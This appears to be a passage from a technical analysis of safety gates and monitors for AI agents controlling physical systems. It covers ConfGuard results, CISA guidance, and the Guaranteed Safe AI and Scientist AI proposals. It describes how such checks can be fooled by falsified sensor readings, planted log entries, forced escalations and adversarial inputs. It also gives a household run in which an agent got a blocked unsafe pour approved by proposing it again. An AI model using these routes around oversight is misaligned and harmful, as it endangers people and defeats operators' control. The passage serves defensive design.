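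Using a different language model as the checker provides a weaker kind of independence, because both models still read the same text. It may also make the gate less effective. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the gate raised Qwen's safety score by 8.3 points when Qwen made the predictions itself, but by only 2.7 with Gemini as the predictor and 3.7 with DeepSeek. The starting scores differed by up to 2 points between these runs, so part of the gap may be chance. The test also included no attacker, so it couldn't measure the benefit of independence.

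The trusted base, meaning the parts that the final decision depends on, should be as small as possible and preferably consist of program code that an engineer can read. Such code needn't slow the agent down. *ConfGuard*'s two checks and the provenance monitor together took about 105 microseconds, while the language model typically took 23 seconds to answer. By contrast, a gate that calls a language model several times per task gives outsiders' text several chances to influence the verdict.

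CISA's advice on network design partly serves the same purpose. CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system and the AI system has no permanent connection back in. This makes it harder for an attacker to reach the plant through the AI system, but it doesn't ensure that the data are accurate when they leave the plant.

CISA's warning against letting language models make safety decisions also fits this rule. A plant that follows the warning could still let a language model object to commands, provided that every command also has to pass a conventional check. An attacker who deceives the language model then still cannot get a command approved if the conventional check refuses it.

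The guidance is clear that doubtful cases need a safe default. It calls for failsafe mechanisms that return a process to conventional automation or manual control, and for thresholds at which this happens. But a deceived check may not look doubtful. A threshold on the AI's performance would not have caught the grid check's failure, because its residuals looked normal while it approved unsafe requests.

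The default also has to suit the action, because stopping isn't always safe. A blocked action shouldn't become acceptable just because the agent proposes it again. In one household run, the gate stopped an agent from pouring water next to a live power strip and advised it to switch the strip off first. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't allow it. When the agent proposed pouring again, the model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, and the gate let it pour beside the live strip. A rule requiring a relevant change before a second attempt would have prevented this.

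The guidance's largest gap is in limiting forced escalation, because it doesn't discuss an attacker who sets off alarms on purpose. It treats false alarms as a fault of the AI system that distracts operators and causes needless downtime. In its worked example of a maintenance system, false alarms must be rare and come with enough context to act on. It also advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events. If one decision in 10,000 is dangerous and the check wrongly stops 5% of the rest, staff will see about 500 false alarms for each dangerous decision.

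Under *ConfGuard*'s forced-escalation attack, the average decision cost $43 in staff time, compared with $6.90 in total without an attack. Once the number of escalations reaches a set limit, the system could return the affected engines to fixed inspection intervals, which depend on neither the agent nor the altered readings. This would lead to some unnecessary inspections.

### Proposals that rest safety on a gatekeeper

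Two proposals for controlling much more capable AI systems also depend on a predictive gatekeeper. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model, a precise specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier. The verifier has to prove that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bound the probability that it doesn't.

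Such a proof covers hostile inputs only if the world model includes them. In the tank example, the limit is 90%, the sensor falsely reads 55% and the true level is 70%. If the model treats the sensor as accurate, adding 30 points can be proved safe. If the model allows for a sensor error of up to 15 points in either direction, the proof has to cover every level from 40% to 70%, and it fails because the tank might reach 100%. Like any safety margin, this allowance can also block actions that are safe, and someone still has to decide how large an error an attacker could cause.

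In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed the "Scientist AI", a system with no goals of its own. It would estimate the probability that another system's action causes harm, and a gate could block the action if that probability exceeded a set limit. It is meant to consider several explanations of the evidence at once, which could include sensor tampering. If tampering would mean a true level of 70% in the tank example, and the Scientist AI gave tampering a 10% probability, it would estimate the risk of overfilling at 10% or more, and a gate with a 1% limit would block the action. The design also treats text as something to explain, not automatically as fact, which would help against planted log entries.

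But the Scientist AI would itself be a learned model, so an attacker might search for inputs that make it underestimate the probability of tampering. Bengio and colleagues expect its estimates to improve with more computation. Experiments are needed to show whether the estimates would improve faster than an attacker's search, but both proposals are research plans and include no experiments on falsified measurements.
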